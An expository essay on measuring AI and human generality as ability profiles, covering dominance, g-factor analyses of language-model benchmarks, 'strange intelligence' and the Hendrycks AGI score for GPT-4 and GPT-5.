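# Defining generality as a profile of abilities, and comparing the generality of AI and people

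## What does it mean to describe intelligence as a profile of abilities?

An ability profile is a list of scores, one for each domain, that describes what a single agent can do. The agent may be a person, an animal or a machine, and the domains may be arithmetic, reading, memory, face recognition or anything else the investigator chooses to test. Psychologists have long drawn up profiles of people. AI researchers now do the same for AI systems, mostly because the scales people use for one another describe those systems poorly. For example, a program can beat every living chess player and be unable to read a street sign.

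The other way to compare minds is to put them all on one line, from less intelligent to more. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, call this the linear model. It usually places "narrow" AI, which does one job or a few, below humans, a human-level system beside them, and a superintelligence, which would outdo people in practically every domain, above them. The position of narrow AI already looks odd, since Deep Blue, the computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, can only rank low because of all the things it did not do. The online essay *Let’s stop making “Intelligence scale” graphs with humans and AI* makes the same point with animals. A chimpanzee probably picks a path through the trees better than an athletic man does, and bees can reportedly count to four or five, which is more than some mammals can, so it is unclear where on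 the line a bee belongs. Another essay, *intelligence is jagged*, describes ability as peaks and valleys, and "jaggedness" has become the common word for large differences between an AI system's scores, judged against what people find easy or hard.

Predictions of an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems build better AI systems at a growing pace, often come with a graph of intelligence over time. Chilson and Schwitzgebel point out that the intelligence axis measures nothing unless intelligence has a linear ordering. The prediction could still hold without one. One contributor to the online discussion *contra alexander on the bitter lesson and iq* thinks the argument is only "slightly weaker" if intelligence is a bundle of cognitive capacities. This seems right as long as all the capacities that matter for building AI grow, even if others don't.

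The linear model gives each agent a single number (a scalar), while a profile is an ordered list of numbers (a vector). *The Geometry of Benchmarks* (2025) sorts tests into families, such as reasoning, memory and tool use, and writes the index of an agent π as the vector (F₁(π), F₂(π), …, Fₘ(π)). Each entry is the agent's worst result on any battery of tests in the corresponding family. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a proposal from Google DeepMind, instead divides cognition into ten faculties and calls the result a cognitive profile.

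### Two agents with the same average

Take two agents and four domains, with every score out of 100.

| Agent | Domain 1 | Domain 2 | Domain 3 | Domain 4 | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 0 |
| B | 100 | 100 | 20 | 20 | 60 | 40 |

The mean is the sum of the scores divided by their number, so 240 / 4 = 60 for both agents. It measures the *level* of a profile, how high the scores are overall. The standard deviation measures the *spread*, here the unevenness of the scores across domains. To get it, take each score's distance from the mean, square the distances, average the squares, and take the square root. A's distances are all zero. B's are 40, 40, −40 and −40; each square is 1,600, so the average is 1,600 and the root is 40. (Statisticians who treat the four domains as a sample from a larger set divide by three instead of four, which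 puts B at about 46 and leaves A at zero.)

The phrase "general intelligence" conflates these two quantities. Someone who asks whether a system has it may want to know how high the system's scores are or how evenly they are spread. A and B have the same level, but if generality means evenness, A is much more general than B.

These calculations assume that 60 points in one domain mean the same as 60 in another, which is rarely obvious. The usual remedy is to convert scores to percentiles, which compare an agent with a reference group of people. An agent at the 90th percentile outscores 90 per cent of the group. Percentiles give every domain a common unit, but they can also change the shape of a profile. Suppose that nine in ten people in the group score above 60 in domain 1, but only one in ten does in domain 4. A's scores of 60 in these domains then become the 10th percentile in domain 1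 and the 90th in domain 4, so its profile is no longer flat.

Even if the raw scores are left as they are, though, which agent ranks as more intelligent depends on how much each domain counts. A beats B by 40 points in domains 3 and 4 and loses by 40 in domains 1 and 2. Suppose the weights add up to 1, and the first two domains together have a weight of w. A's weighted average is 60 for any w. B's is 100w + 20(1 − w), or 20 + 80w, which exceeds 60 exactly when w is more than one half. The ranking can also change with how the domains are divided, even if they all count equally. If domain 1 is split into two subdomains, in both of which B scores 100 and A scores 60, B's mean across the five domains rises from 60 to 68, while A's stays at 60.

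Chilson and Schwitzgebel base much of their argument on this. They imagine someone sorting all cognitive tasks into types, weighting the types, scoring a system on each and combining the results, perhaps with a penalty for gross incompetence at anything important. The system might score 3.56 on this Model X and get a very different figure on a Model Y that is about as plausible. They conclude that any reduction of general intelligence to one quantity is arbitrary. The argument is hard to answer for pairs like A and B, but it doesn't apply when one agent is ahead on every type of task, because no choice of positive weights can reverse that order.

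An agent *dominates* another if it scores at least as well in every domain and better in at least one. Dominance is the only ranking of profiles that needs no weights. An agent C with 70 in all four domains dominates A but not B. An agent D with 100, 100, 60 and 60 dominates both. D also shows a problem with treating evenness as a virtue, because it scores 40 points higher than A in two domains and the same in the other two, yet its standard deviation is 20 and A's is zero.

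Some of the thresholds that researchers propose for AI work like dominance. For example, Burnell and colleagues single out a system that scores above the human median, the score of the person in the middle, in all ten of their faculties. Such a system dominates an imaginary person with the median score in every faculty, and we can say so without deciding whether memory matters more than attention.

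Without weights, many pairs of agents can't be ranked. If scores in different domains were independent, two equally matched agents would each have an even chance of scoring higher in any domain. The chance that one dominated the other, by scoring higher in all n domains, would be 2 × (1/2)ⁿ, which is 1 in 8 for four domains and 1 in 512 for ten. But real scores tend to rise and fall together, as they do among people, where one statistical factor, the g factor, accounts for much of the variation. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) found something comparable when it estimated the capabilities of AI systems on eight dimensions. The systems' profiles had broadly similar shapes, with language and semantic memory among the strongest dimensions and action planning among the weakest. They differed in overall level, with Google's two Gemini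 3 models at the top. Something close to dominance should therefore be common between systems like these.

A single ranking of AI models will not hold for every task. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) fits one capability number to each model and finds that this number predicts benchmark scores well. It also acknowledges that one model may beat another at coding but lose to it on tasks that involve images. It cites an analysis of nearly the same data that found a profile common among Anthropic's Claude models of the time, which were strong at coding but poor at vision and mathematics.

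One could also rank agents by their wins and ignore the margins. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) compares two agents only by the sets of environments in which each outperforms the other, so a lead of 10,000 points in an environment helps no more than a lead of 0.00001. With this method, 40 points need not mean the same thing in every domain. The problem of weights remains, however, because A and B win two domains each and something must determine which pair of wins is decisive. An ultrafilter is a rule that settles every such case consistently. But if the list of domains is finite, any such rule makes the entire decision depend on one domain, so the construction is interesting only when there are infinitely many environments.

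### High scores without breadth, and breadth without high scores

One profile can have a higher level than another but be less general. Chilson and Schwitzgebel discuss "calendrical savants", people who can name the weekday of any date across decades or even centuries and who also have a cognitive or developmental disability. (They add that the label has fed a stereotype of autistic people, and they cite a proposal to treat such skills as part of ordinary human variation.) Across four domains, a savant might score 100, 20, 20 and 20, with a mean of 40 and a standard deviation of about 35. A software assistant that can handle every sort of request, but only simple ones, might score 30 in all four domains. It could set reminders, add up a bill, translate a menu and describe a photograph. Its level is lower than the savant's, but its scores are perfectly even.

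*Position* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), which proposes "levels of AGI", builds this separation into a table. The rows stand for performance, or how well a system does a task compared with people. The columns stand for generality, or the range of tasks on which it reaches a target level of performance. AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, is in the narrow column but in a high row, at or above the 99th percentile of skilled adults. ChatGPT, as of September 2023, is in the general column and the lowest row for AI, equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person. Morris and colleagues want any definition to include both quantities. They consider a system's breadth insufficient if it can attempt mathematics and code but does not reliably get them right.

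Breadth above a threshold is not quite the same as evenness. At a threshold of 50, A clears it in four domains and B in two, but at 70, B still clears it in two and A in none. Evenness alone doesn't require much ability, since an agent that scores 5 in every domain is exactly as even as A but can do almost nothing.

### Where the term "artificial general intelligence" came from

The physicist Mark Gubrud used the phrase "artificial general intelligence" in 1997, in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a paper about the arms races that molecular manufacturing and military automation might set off. In the passage that Morris and colleagues quote, he describes systems that rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed, that can reason with general knowledge, and that could replace human intelligence in nearly any phase of industrial or military operations.

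The phrase came into AI research from a different source. Goertzel, in *Who coined the term "AGI"?*, recalls that in about 2002 he and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book provisionally titled "Real AI", a title he knew was too controversial. He asked friends for alternatives, and Shane Legg, who had once worked for him, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". Burnell and colleagues, who include Legg, date his suggestion to 2001 and add that he did not know of Gubrud's paper.

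Goertzel, who helped spread the term "AGI", liked its similarity to the g factor. He was less happy with the word "general", because every real system will be better at some kinds of problem than at others, and so none will ever be totally general. Some systems can still be more general than others, and in *Toward a Formal Characterization of Real-World General Intelligence* (2010) he offered a measure of the "degree of generality" to separate general AI from narrow AI. He was already distinguishing generality from degree of intelligence, which the everyday use of "AGI" tends not to do.

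### Which scores, which people, and knowledge or learning

Legg and Goertzel described AGI as a machine that can do the cognitive tasks that people can typically do. Morris and colleagues reply that this description leaves open "what tasks?" and "which people?". Anyone who compiles a profile of abilities has to answer both questions and also decide whether to measure what an agent already knows or how fast it learns.

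A profile has no entries until somebody chooses the tasks, and splitting domain 1 showed how much that choice can affect the profile. Each entry also summarizes many tests. *The Geometry of Benchmarks* takes the worst result in each family. Taking the average instead would usually raise the same agent's scores, and by more in some families than in others, so both the level and the spread of the scores would change.

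*The Relativity of AGI* (2026) argues that "human level" has no well-defined reference point. Even if a representative human is the baseline, human competence reflects adaptation to a narrow set of ecological and cultural tasks, and people routinely fail at arithmetic with large numbers that machines do easily. The paper concludes that the comparison is sociological and defines nothing. That conclusion seems too hasty for profiles, because a percentile is openly a comparison with a group and is well defined once someone names the group.

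Researchers propose different comparison groups. Burnell and colleagues propose a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. Morris and colleagues, for every level above their lowest, count only adults who have the skill in question, so they would compare a system's English writing with that of fluent, literate people. The same system may draft contracts better than nearly everyone in a representative sample but look mediocre among lawyers.

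The choice between knowledge and learning is more basic because it affects what a score measures. *Defining intelligence* (Gignac and Szodorai, 2024) defines human intelligence as the maximal capacity to achieve a *novel* goal through perceptual and cognitive processes. Its definition for artificial systems is the same, except that computational algorithms replace those processes. Gignac and Szodorai call success at practised tasks achievement or expertise, and they judged from the evidence available in early 2024 that AI systems had shown more of these than of intelligence. Psychologists make a related distinction between crystallized intelligence, which is accumulated knowledge and skill, and fluid intelligence, which is the capacity for flexible reasoning. Chilson and Schwitzgebel doubt that anyone can weigh one against the other without being arbitrary.

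Burnell and colleagues include learning as one of ten domains. The AI researcher François Chollet instead defines intelligence by how efficiently a system acquires new skills. Suppose that A has a twin that also scores 60 in every domain but needed a thousand times as much practice to get there. The two have the same mean and standard deviation, and neither dominates the other. On Chollet's definition, A is far more intelligent than its twin if they started with the same knowledge.

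## Do the abilities reduce to a single number?

The choice of domains and weights would matter much less if almost everyone were about as good at reading, memory and everything else as they were at arithmetic. Any sensible set of tests would then rank people in nearly the same order, whatever the weights, and a single number could stand in for the whole profile.

People's abilities partly reduce to a single number. In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that scores on very different mental tests correlate positively, so someone who scores above average on one test will probably do so on the others. Psychologists call this pattern the positive manifold, and Spearman explained it with a single quantity, g, for "general intelligence". *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) reviews later evidence that the pattern appears across test batteries, populations and cultures, and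 that values of g from independently constructed batteries correlate at more than 0.95.

### How one factor comes out of many tests

The analyst first rescales every test so that its scores have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 across the people who took it. (Variance is the square of the standard deviation.) Ten tests then have a total variance of 10. The analyst next finds the weighted sum of the ten scores that varies most from person to person, with the squared weights adding up to 1. Statisticians call this sum the first principal component. If its variance is λ, it explains λ/10 of the total variance.

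When every pair of p tests has the same positive correlation r, λ = 1 + (p − 1)r. Ten tests that correlate at 0.5 give λ = 5.5, so the share λ/p is 55 per cent, which falls within the 40 to 60 per cent that Krakauer reports as typical for people. Ten unrelated tests would give 10 per cent. The share also depends on the number of tests. Four tests that correlate at 0.5 give 62.5 per cent, so a high share from a short battery partly reflects how few tests it has.

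Factor analysis is closely related to this method. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, writes it as x = Lf + e. Here x is the list of one person's test scores and f is the list of hidden factors. L holds the "loadings", which measure how strongly each test depends on each factor, and e is whatever is peculiar to each test, including luck. Principal components analysis has no e term. With a single factor, the square of a test's loading is the fraction of its variance that the factor explains, and the average of these squares is the factor's share. The ten tests above have loadings of about 0.71, so the factor's share is 50 per cent, compared with 55 per cent under principal components.

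If g explains 50 per cent of the variance in test scores, a person's profile can still be quite uneven. Predictions of individual test scores from g alone would typically be off by √0.5, or about 71 per cent, of the scores' standard deviation. If g explains 75 per cent, the typical error is half a standard deviation, and at 90 per cent it is about a third.

None of this shows why the tests correlate. In 1916 Godfrey Thomson pointed out that overlap between tests would be enough to make them correlate. If there are 100 small, independent skills and each test draws on 50 of them at random, any two tests will share about 25 skills and so correlate at about 25/50 = 0.5. A single factor will then explain half the variance, even though none of the skills is general. Krakauer therefore distinguishes "psychometric" g, a well-established statistical regularity, from "psychological" g, a single capacity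 that would cause the regularity but may not exist.

### The same analysis on language models

Researchers have repeated Spearman's exercise on language models, using benchmarks (standard sets of questions with known answers) instead of mental tests.

Kearns dates the first attempt to 2023, when Burnell, Hao, Conway and Hernández-Orallo published *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*. They analysed 29 models released up to January of that year and found three factors, which they labelled comprehension, language modelling and reasoning. The tasks correlated at 0.56 on average, so there was a positive manifold, but no single factor stood out. The statistical fit was poor by the usual standards, as they expected with so few models.

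Ilić and Gignac had far more data in 2024. They took 3,862 models from a public leaderboard, removed redundant ones to leave 591, and analysed scores on 12 tests. They expected to find several abilities from CHC theory, a standard hierarchy of human abilities, but couldn't get such a model to fit. A model with a general factor and a factor for reading, writing and specialized knowledge did fit. The general factor had an average loading of 0.81 and explained about 66 per cent of the variance. Krakauer says that Ilić and Gignac took this factor as a sign of achievement, akin to crystallized intelligence, and found little evidence of fluid intelligence.

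Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, analysed 156 models on 10 widely used benchmarks. They retained one factor using parallel analysis, which keeps a factor only if it is larger than those found in random data of the same size. This factor explained 75 per cent of the variance, and every benchmark had a loading above 0.76 on it.

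Krakauer reports a higher figure from far fewer models. He collected scores for 39 models on 14 benchmarks, but more than half the cells in his table are empty, and only 19 models have scores on all five of his core benchmarks. The five cover general knowledge (MMLU), school arithmetic (GSM8K), competition mathematics (MATH), programming (HumanEval) and graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond). The first principal component explains 90 per cent of the variance and weights the five benchmarks almost equally.

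Krakauer says that all the pairwise correlations are positive, but he counts 28 of them for a list of six benchmarks in one sentence and 15 for the core five in another. A battery of n benchmarks has n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so six benchmarks have 15 pairs and five have 10, while 28 pairs would require eight benchmarks. The miscounts don't change the sign of any correlation. However, one of the fifteen correlations, between programming and a harder version of the general-knowledge test, is only 0.04, so those two are practically unrelated.

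### Does the factor weaken over time?

Models released over several years tend to show a strong factor because developers build each model to improve on the last, so later models are better than earlier ones at everything. To deal with this, Krakauer fits a straight line through each benchmark's scores against release date and analyses only the deviations from it. He also analyses models from short periods separately.

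| Models on the five core benchmarks | Number of models | Share of the first component |
|---|---|---|
| All | 19 | 90% |
| All, with the trend over time removed | 19 | 77% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 7 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 77% |

About 13 points of the 90 per cent therefore come from general progress. The drop from 92 to 77 per cent is the "fall" in Krakauer's title. He attributes it to developers taking different approaches. Until early 2024 nearly all of them made larger versions of the same kind of model, and afterwards some specialized in code while others trained models to reason at length before answering. In an analysis with four benchmarks, the share falls further, to 64 per cent, for models released from September 2024 on. That figure comes from only four models, which are too few to test.

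Seven models per period is also a small sample. Krakauer's significance tests confirm a first factor in each period but don't compare the two periods directly. A separate test for a turning point uses heavily overlapping samples, as he acknowledges. Saturation could also explain at least some of the fall. The average score rose from 59 to 80 per cent between the two periods, and when most models get close to full marks on a test, few differences are left to correlate. Krakauer discusses saturation elsewhere but doesn't allow for it when he compares the periods.

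He also subtracts the first component from the scores. Seven of the ten remaining correlations are negative, and the average is −0.24. He concludes that, beneath the general factor, models trade off one skill against another. But the subtraction produces most of this result. If the component weights five benchmarks equally, each model's five remainders must add up to zero, and if they are about equally variable, their average correlation has to be about −1/4. Competition mathematics and graduate science still correlate at 0.59 after the subtraction, and school arithmetic and programming at 0.53. This hints at two kinds of strength, one in hard reasoning and one in routine execution, but the data cover only 19 models.

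### What a strong factor leaves open

If larger studies confirm that one factor explains 75 or even 90 per cent of the variation in scores, we could rank models fairly well by one number. But we wouldn't know whether any of them was general, because the analysis begins by subtracting each test's average. For example, three systems might score 60, 70 and 80 in mathematics, and each might get the same score in vision as in mathematics. The correlation between the tests would be 1, and one factor would explain all the variation. If the vision test were harder and every system scored 55 points lower on it, their vision scores would be 5, 15 and 25. The correlation would still be 1 and the factor would still explain all the variation, but the three even profiles would have become very lopsided.

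Conversely, every profile in a population can be nearly flat without there being a general factor. Suppose four systems have the pairs of scores (61, 61), (61, 59), (59, 61) and (59, 59). All four profiles are nearly flat, but the correlation between the two scores is zero, so there is no general factor. A factor describes how the members of a population differ from one another, but we could measure how even an agent's scores are even if it belonged to no population.

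In the example with three systems, the battery at least included vision, but an ability that no benchmark covers cannot affect the factor. Federiakin (2025), in *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology*, argues that no set of questions, however large, can be proven to represent all of "intelligence" or "mathematical reasoning", because people and models can show these characteristics in endlessly many situations.

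Haznitrama and colleagues adapted three neuropsychological tests and gave them to ten models from 2025. In one test, the player searches boxes for hidden tokens and loses marks for pointless searches. GPT-5 scored 0.631 out of 1 when it saw the boxes only as an image, and 0.989 when text accompanied the image, although the text added no new information. People scored 0.963 on an easy image version and 0.878 on a hard one. Another test was Raven's Progressive Matrices, a set of pattern puzzles that psychologists treat as the standard measure of fluid intelligence. For these few models, scores on the image version of Raven's correlated at only 0.09 with average scores on ordinary benchmarks, so the average barely predicted how well a model solved the visual puzzles.

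Another problem is that a sample of several hundred language models may contain far fewer independent cases than its size suggests. Developers train the models on overlapping internet text, use much the same architecture (the transformer) and tune them against the same famous benchmarks.

According to an argument from online forums, this worry also applies to people, because g arises from their shared architecture. Human brains follow a common plan, so anything that makes one work better, such as good health, tends to help with every test. A mind with a different design need not combine its strengths in the same way. If people and pocket calculators were tested together on arithmetic and reading, the calculators would come top in arithmetic and bottom in reading, and the correlation between the two tests could turn negative. Krakauer also traces the positive manifold in people to a shared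 cognitive architecture. If this is right, g is a scale for comparing people with one another, and the factor in language models is a scale for comparing those models with one another, but neither can be used to compare a person with a model.

Among language models, the obvious common cause is size, the number of adjustable values (parameters) in a model. Kearns studied 4,395 models on 19 reasoning and language tasks. Using a standard factor analysis, he found one dominant factor that accounted for 72 per cent of the variance that the factors jointly explain. (The studies above report shares of a larger total, so the percentages aren't comparable.) Size accounted for about 47 per cent of the variation in that factor. When he removed the effect of size from the scores, the average correlation between tasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48. When he then included size in the factor analysis and also allowed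 for an S-shaped relation between capability and score, two large factors replaced the dominant one, with 41 and 36 per cent.

Kearns concludes that the dominant factor appears to be a proxy for size, but his results support a weaker claim. A correlation of 0.48 is still substantial, and the S-shaped relation alone, without size, splits the factor in almost the same way, into 41 and 37 per cent. If larger models do better at nearly everything, then size causes a general capability, and identifying that cause doesn't rule out the capability.

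### Predicting new tests

Defenders of g can respond to much of this by saying that a number is useful, whatever its cause, if it predicts how someone will do on a test they haven't taken. In people, g predicts job performance, educational attainment and health.

Kearns ran a demanding version of this check on language models. He held back each of 19 tasks in turn and estimated each model's capabilities from the other 18. He used the lowest 80 per cent of scores on the held-back task to learn how those capabilities relate to it, and then predicted the top 20 per cent. The average squared error was 1.16 for his own method and 1.47 for principal components, a difference that was not statistically significant. Predictions from size alone had an error of 3.56. So a model's results on other tasks contain information about its results on a new one that its size does not. However, both of the better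 methods used five numbers per model, so the experiment supports a short profile at least as well as it supports a single number.

Haznitrama and colleagues found that the average score on their three tests correlated at 0.86 with the average of 11 standard benchmarks. Because they tested only ten models, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.5 to 0.97, but it is almost certainly positive. The three tests include the image puzzles, which had a correlation of 0.09. A general factor may therefore predict the average of several new tests well but predict one of them badly, which is a drawback for anyone who needs a system for one job.

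### Strange intelligence

Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue that a linear scale has other problems besides arbitrary weights. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments, and it is more general when the range of goals and environments is wider. They allow that IQ tests may track some broader set of capacities in people, but this would be a correlation "in one species". A language model that scores higher than the average person on an IQ test may still lack the other abilities that usually go with a high score in people. This argument is similar to the one from shared architecture.

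The factor analyses count against part of their case. They say that a linear scale loses a huge amount of information to the extent that the correlations between dimensions are weak, and they agree with the psychologist Howard Gardner that human intellectual skills correlate poorly. That is hard to reconcile with the positive manifold, at least for the skills that psychologists usually test, and the correlations between text benchmarks are stronger still. Their best defence is that such tests sample a small part of what minds do. They mention five-finger grasping, understanding speech and responding to emotional cues, which all require intelligence but don't obviously belong in the same construct as verbal puzzles.

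Chilson and Schwitzgebel's more original idea is "strange intelligence". An intelligence is familiar to the degree that it resembles our own. A strange one mixes superhuman and subhuman abilities, sometimes within a single domain. An image classifier may identify objects correctly in a vast range of conditions but confuse a strawberry with a toy poodle. Researchers can also make a classifier mislabel a picture every time by changing it too slightly for anyone to notice. Some critics take such errors as proof that the classifier has no understanding of what it labels. Chilson and Schwitzgebel reply that people fall for optical illusions, yet nobody concludes that they lack general intelligence. They also cite 2019 experiments by Ilyas and colleagues, which indicate that classifiers respond consistently to image features that people can't see. On this account, the mistakes come from a method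 of recognition that is alien to us but usually works.

A profile with one score per domain doesn't show which errors an agent makes. Two agents may both score 95 in image recognition, even if one fails on blurred photographs that everybody gets wrong and the other fails on sharp photographs of strawberries. Factor analysis uses the same scores, so it can't distinguish the two agents either.

Haznitrama and colleagues looked beyond total scores to check whether the versions of their tests that people found hard were also hard for the models. The median rank correlation between people was 0.79. Gemini 3 Pro's correlation with people was also 0.79 and GPT-5's was 0.72, but the other eight models were near zero or negative, so they tended to do relatively well where people struggled. This is good evidence of strangeness in most of the models. But the two exceptions were also the two strongest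 models, so strangeness may fade as models improve, whereas Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect it to persist. The evidence for fading is only a hint, because the study had only a few human participants and three kinds of test.

They conclude that one bizarre failure does not refute a claim of general intelligence, just as a good result on one IQ test does not establish it. This seems right for isolated failures, but a system that often fails on easy cases should score lower in that domain, even if its method is very unlike a person's.

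### Keeping generality and dropping intelligence

Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, propose measuring the generality of AI systems directly, instead of measuring their intelligence. They identify three assumptions behind intelligence tests for models: "generality", that a system should do well across a broad range of tasks; "stability", that some fixed set of tasks can reveal how well it does; and "realism", that success comes from an underlying property, intelligence. They keep only generality. If overlapping demands can explain why scores correlate, as in Thomson's example, then also assuming an underlying intelligence improves no prediction. They add that models which do better on ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, don't reliably do better on LMArena, which ranks models by people's preferences.

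Dhar and colleagues illustrate the independence of the three assumptions with engineers who design robots for handball, badminton and polo. One engineer trains a robot only for handball and badminton, and it fails at polo. Another assumes there is an "athletic intelligence", a list of numbers that determines performance in each sport. Dhar and colleagues say that no finite list can do this because the sports have incompatible requirements, but a list of the robot's scores in the three sports would do it trivially. The important question is whether a list much shorter than the number of tasks would work. The factor analyses suggest that a short list works fairly well for ordinary text benchmarks.

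They formally define generality as the expected performance of a model M on tasks t drawn from a distribution Q, or E[f_M(t)], where f_M(t) is the model's score on a task, between 0 and 1. This is an average weighted by the probabilities in Q, so it measures the level of a profile but not its evenness. Agents A and B, which have the same mean but very different spreads, are equally general by this definition if Q gives the four domains equal probability. With other probabilities, either agent can score higher, so the ranking again depends on the choice of weights.

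Later in the paper, Dhar and colleagues themselves object to plain averages because two systems with the same mean may fail on quite different tasks. They then redefine generality as the inverse of how widely a system's success is spread over levels of difficulty. A system can become more general by one of these definitions while becoming less general by the other.

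## How are the abilities chosen and scored?

Any average of scores depends on which tasks go into it and how much each one counts. Two groups have each tried to settle this with a list of abilities meant to cover all of human cognition. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) takes its list from a theory of how people's test scores correlate, and adds up the results into a single "AGI score". Burnell and colleagues compiled their list from wider reading in psychology, neuroscience and cognitive science, and propose no overall score.

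### The Cattell-Horn-Carroll hierarchy

Hendrycks and colleagues count a system as AGI if it matches or exceeds a well-educated adult in both "versatility" (breadth) and "proficiency" (how well it does within each area). To test this, they use CHC theory, named after the psychologists Raymond Cattell, John Horn and John Carroll. The theory arranges abilities in three layers. The bottom layer contains many narrow abilities, such as memory span (repeating a short list in order) and induction (finding the rule behind a pattern). The middle layer contains the broad abilities, such as working memory and fluid reasoning, and the top layer is g.

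The layers come from repeated factor analysis. The factors that analysts find in people's test scores correlate, because people who are good at one narrow thing tend to be good at certain others. Analysts can therefore run the same procedure on the factors to get broader ones, and once more to get g. Psychologists have been doing this for over a century, and nearly all major intelligence tests that clinicians give to individuals now follow the theory, openly or not. Hendrycks and colleagues call the theory the most empirically validated model of human intelligence. Its critics include Gary Canivez and Eric Youngstrom, who published a paper on its problems in 2019.

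Factor analysis only finds abilities in which people differ. If everyone were equally good at telling a cat from a cushion, scores on a test of it wouldn't vary and the analysis would find no factor, even if the task were very hard for machines. A list drawn from CHC theory may therefore leave out abilities that people find too easy to be worth testing. The theory's hierarchy also may not describe machines, since Ilić and Gignac couldn't fit it to the scores of language models.

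Hendrycks and colleagues accept part of this. Fluid reasoning is a good predictor of how people do on other tests, but they note that it needn't be for AI systems, so they give it no more weight than any other ability. Their use of the theory doesn't depend on machines having the same hierarchy of abilities as people. A checklist of what people can do can still be used to test a machine whose abilities are related differently, though passing one item will then be weaker evidence that the machine can pass the others.

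### Ten domains and a hundred points

The AGI score has ten domains, each worth ten points. Most correspond to one broad ability in CHC theory, but speed combines three and general knowledge combines two. The table shows the results for OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023) and GPT-5 (2025), with each domain rescaled from 0 to 100.

| Domain | What the tests cover | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense, science, social science, history, culture | 80 | 90 |
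| Reading and writing | Letters and words, comprehension, composition, proofreading | 60 | 100 |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic, algebra, geometry, probability, calculus | 40 | 100 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Deduction, induction, other people's beliefs, planning, adapting to new rules | 0 | 70 |
| Working memory | Holding and changing text, sounds and images for a short time | 20 | 40 |
| Long-term memory storage | Retaining new facts, stories and procedures | 0 | 0 |
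| Long-term memory retrieval | Producing ideas and names quickly, without making up facts | 40 | 40 |
| Visual processing | Perceiving, generating, scanning and reasoning about images | 0 | 40 |
| Auditory processing | Speech, voice, rhythm, music | 0 | 60 |
| Speed | Reading, writing, simple sums, reaction times, moving a pointer | 30 | 30 |
| **AGI score** | Average of the ten | **27** | **57** |

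(An earlier version of the paper gave GPT-5 a total of 58.)

GPT-5 scores at least as well as GPT-4 in every domain, so it dominates GPT-4 in the sense defined earlier. Its scores are slightly less even, with a standard deviation of about 31 points compared with 27 for GPT-4, because it improved a lot in mathematics but not at all in storage, retrieval or speed.

### How the graders award points

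Hendrycks and colleagues describe a large collection of tasks, with examples, and a person decides whether the system can do them. They did not publish a dataset that a computer can run. Where a suitable benchmark exists, they usually set a pass mark on it, but they generally treat passing as necessary but not sufficient. They expect graders to rephrase questions, in case a developer trained its model on the published ones, and to use better tests as they appear.

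Each domain is divided into narrower abilities worth between one and six points. General knowledge, for example, has five parts worth two points each. A system gets both points for common sense if it scores above 85 per cent on a test of everyday physical knowledge and above 80 per cent on a test of everyday morality, with no partial credit. In science, it gets one point if it is proficient in one of physics, chemistry and biology, and two points if it is proficient in at least two. Proficiency means earning the top mark on an Advanced Placement exam, which American high-school students take for university credit.

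For induction, the graders use Raven's matrices, the pattern puzzles from the previous section. They present two private sets of puzzles, each in words and as pictures. In each format, a system below the human median gets no points, one between the 50th and 90th percentiles gets one point, and one at the 90th or above gets two. GPT-5 earned two of the four points.

The pass marks make the score easy to explain but rather coarse, because a system can improve without gaining points and then gain several at once when it reaches a pass mark. In the retrieval domain, a system earns four points for not "hallucinating" (making up facts) if it gives false answers to fewer than 5 per cent of the questions on a factual quiz without access to search. A model that cut its rate from 60 to 6 per cent would gain none of these points. In visual perception, a system gets two points if it is proficient at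 one of five tasks and four points if it is proficient at all five, so learning the second, third and fourth adds no points.

A score of 60 also represents different levels of ability in different domains. Speed is measured against the average well-educated adult, while the top mark on an Advanced Placement exam often puts a student at about the 80th percentile of test takers or better. Full marks in algebra require solving competition problems. Many graduates would score well below 100, and Hendrycks and colleagues say that the maximum represents a "highly proficient" person who has mastered all the domains, not someone with a college degree.

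Human grading makes the scores less reliable. Hendrycks and colleagues expect different people to arrive at different scores, and leave readers to decide whether a grader's judgement is reasonable. They don't report how closely two graders agree. Differences between graders matter little for the gap between 27 and 57, but they could account for a gap of two or three points between similar models.

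### Where GPT-5 loses its points

GPT-5 misses 43 of the 100 points. Sixteen of these are in visual processing, auditory processing and the parts of working memory that involve images or sound. It loses another ten for storage, seven for speed and four for hallucination, and the remaining six are scattered. It got full marks for remembering and rearranging text, so its score of 40 for working memory is easy to misread.

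A system with weak vision loses points on visual processing, visual working memory, the pictorial half of the induction test and several speed tests, where GPT-5 was slow with anything but text. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that the domains depend on one another, and some overlap is unavoidable, since a task like watching a film requires sight, hearing and memory. But the overlap makes sight count for more than the 10 per cent assigned to each domain. A well-educated adult who is blind would lose all ten points for visual processing and more elsewhere, and nobody would take this as evidence that they lack general intelligence. Burnell and colleagues are more careful, noting that a system may not need every sense to behave intelligently, although each additional one probably helps.

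### The zero for long-term memory storage

GPT-5 scores zero for storing memories, even though it can recite a great deal of history, because the test covers only new information. In one example, the grader shows the system several faces, each with a name, and asks for the names after 48 hours' worth of other experiences. Other examples use a 3,000-word story, a phone number, an invented cipher, and an instruction to sign off all formal emails in a particular way. The grader must ask the questions in a new session, with external tools such as internet search switched off.

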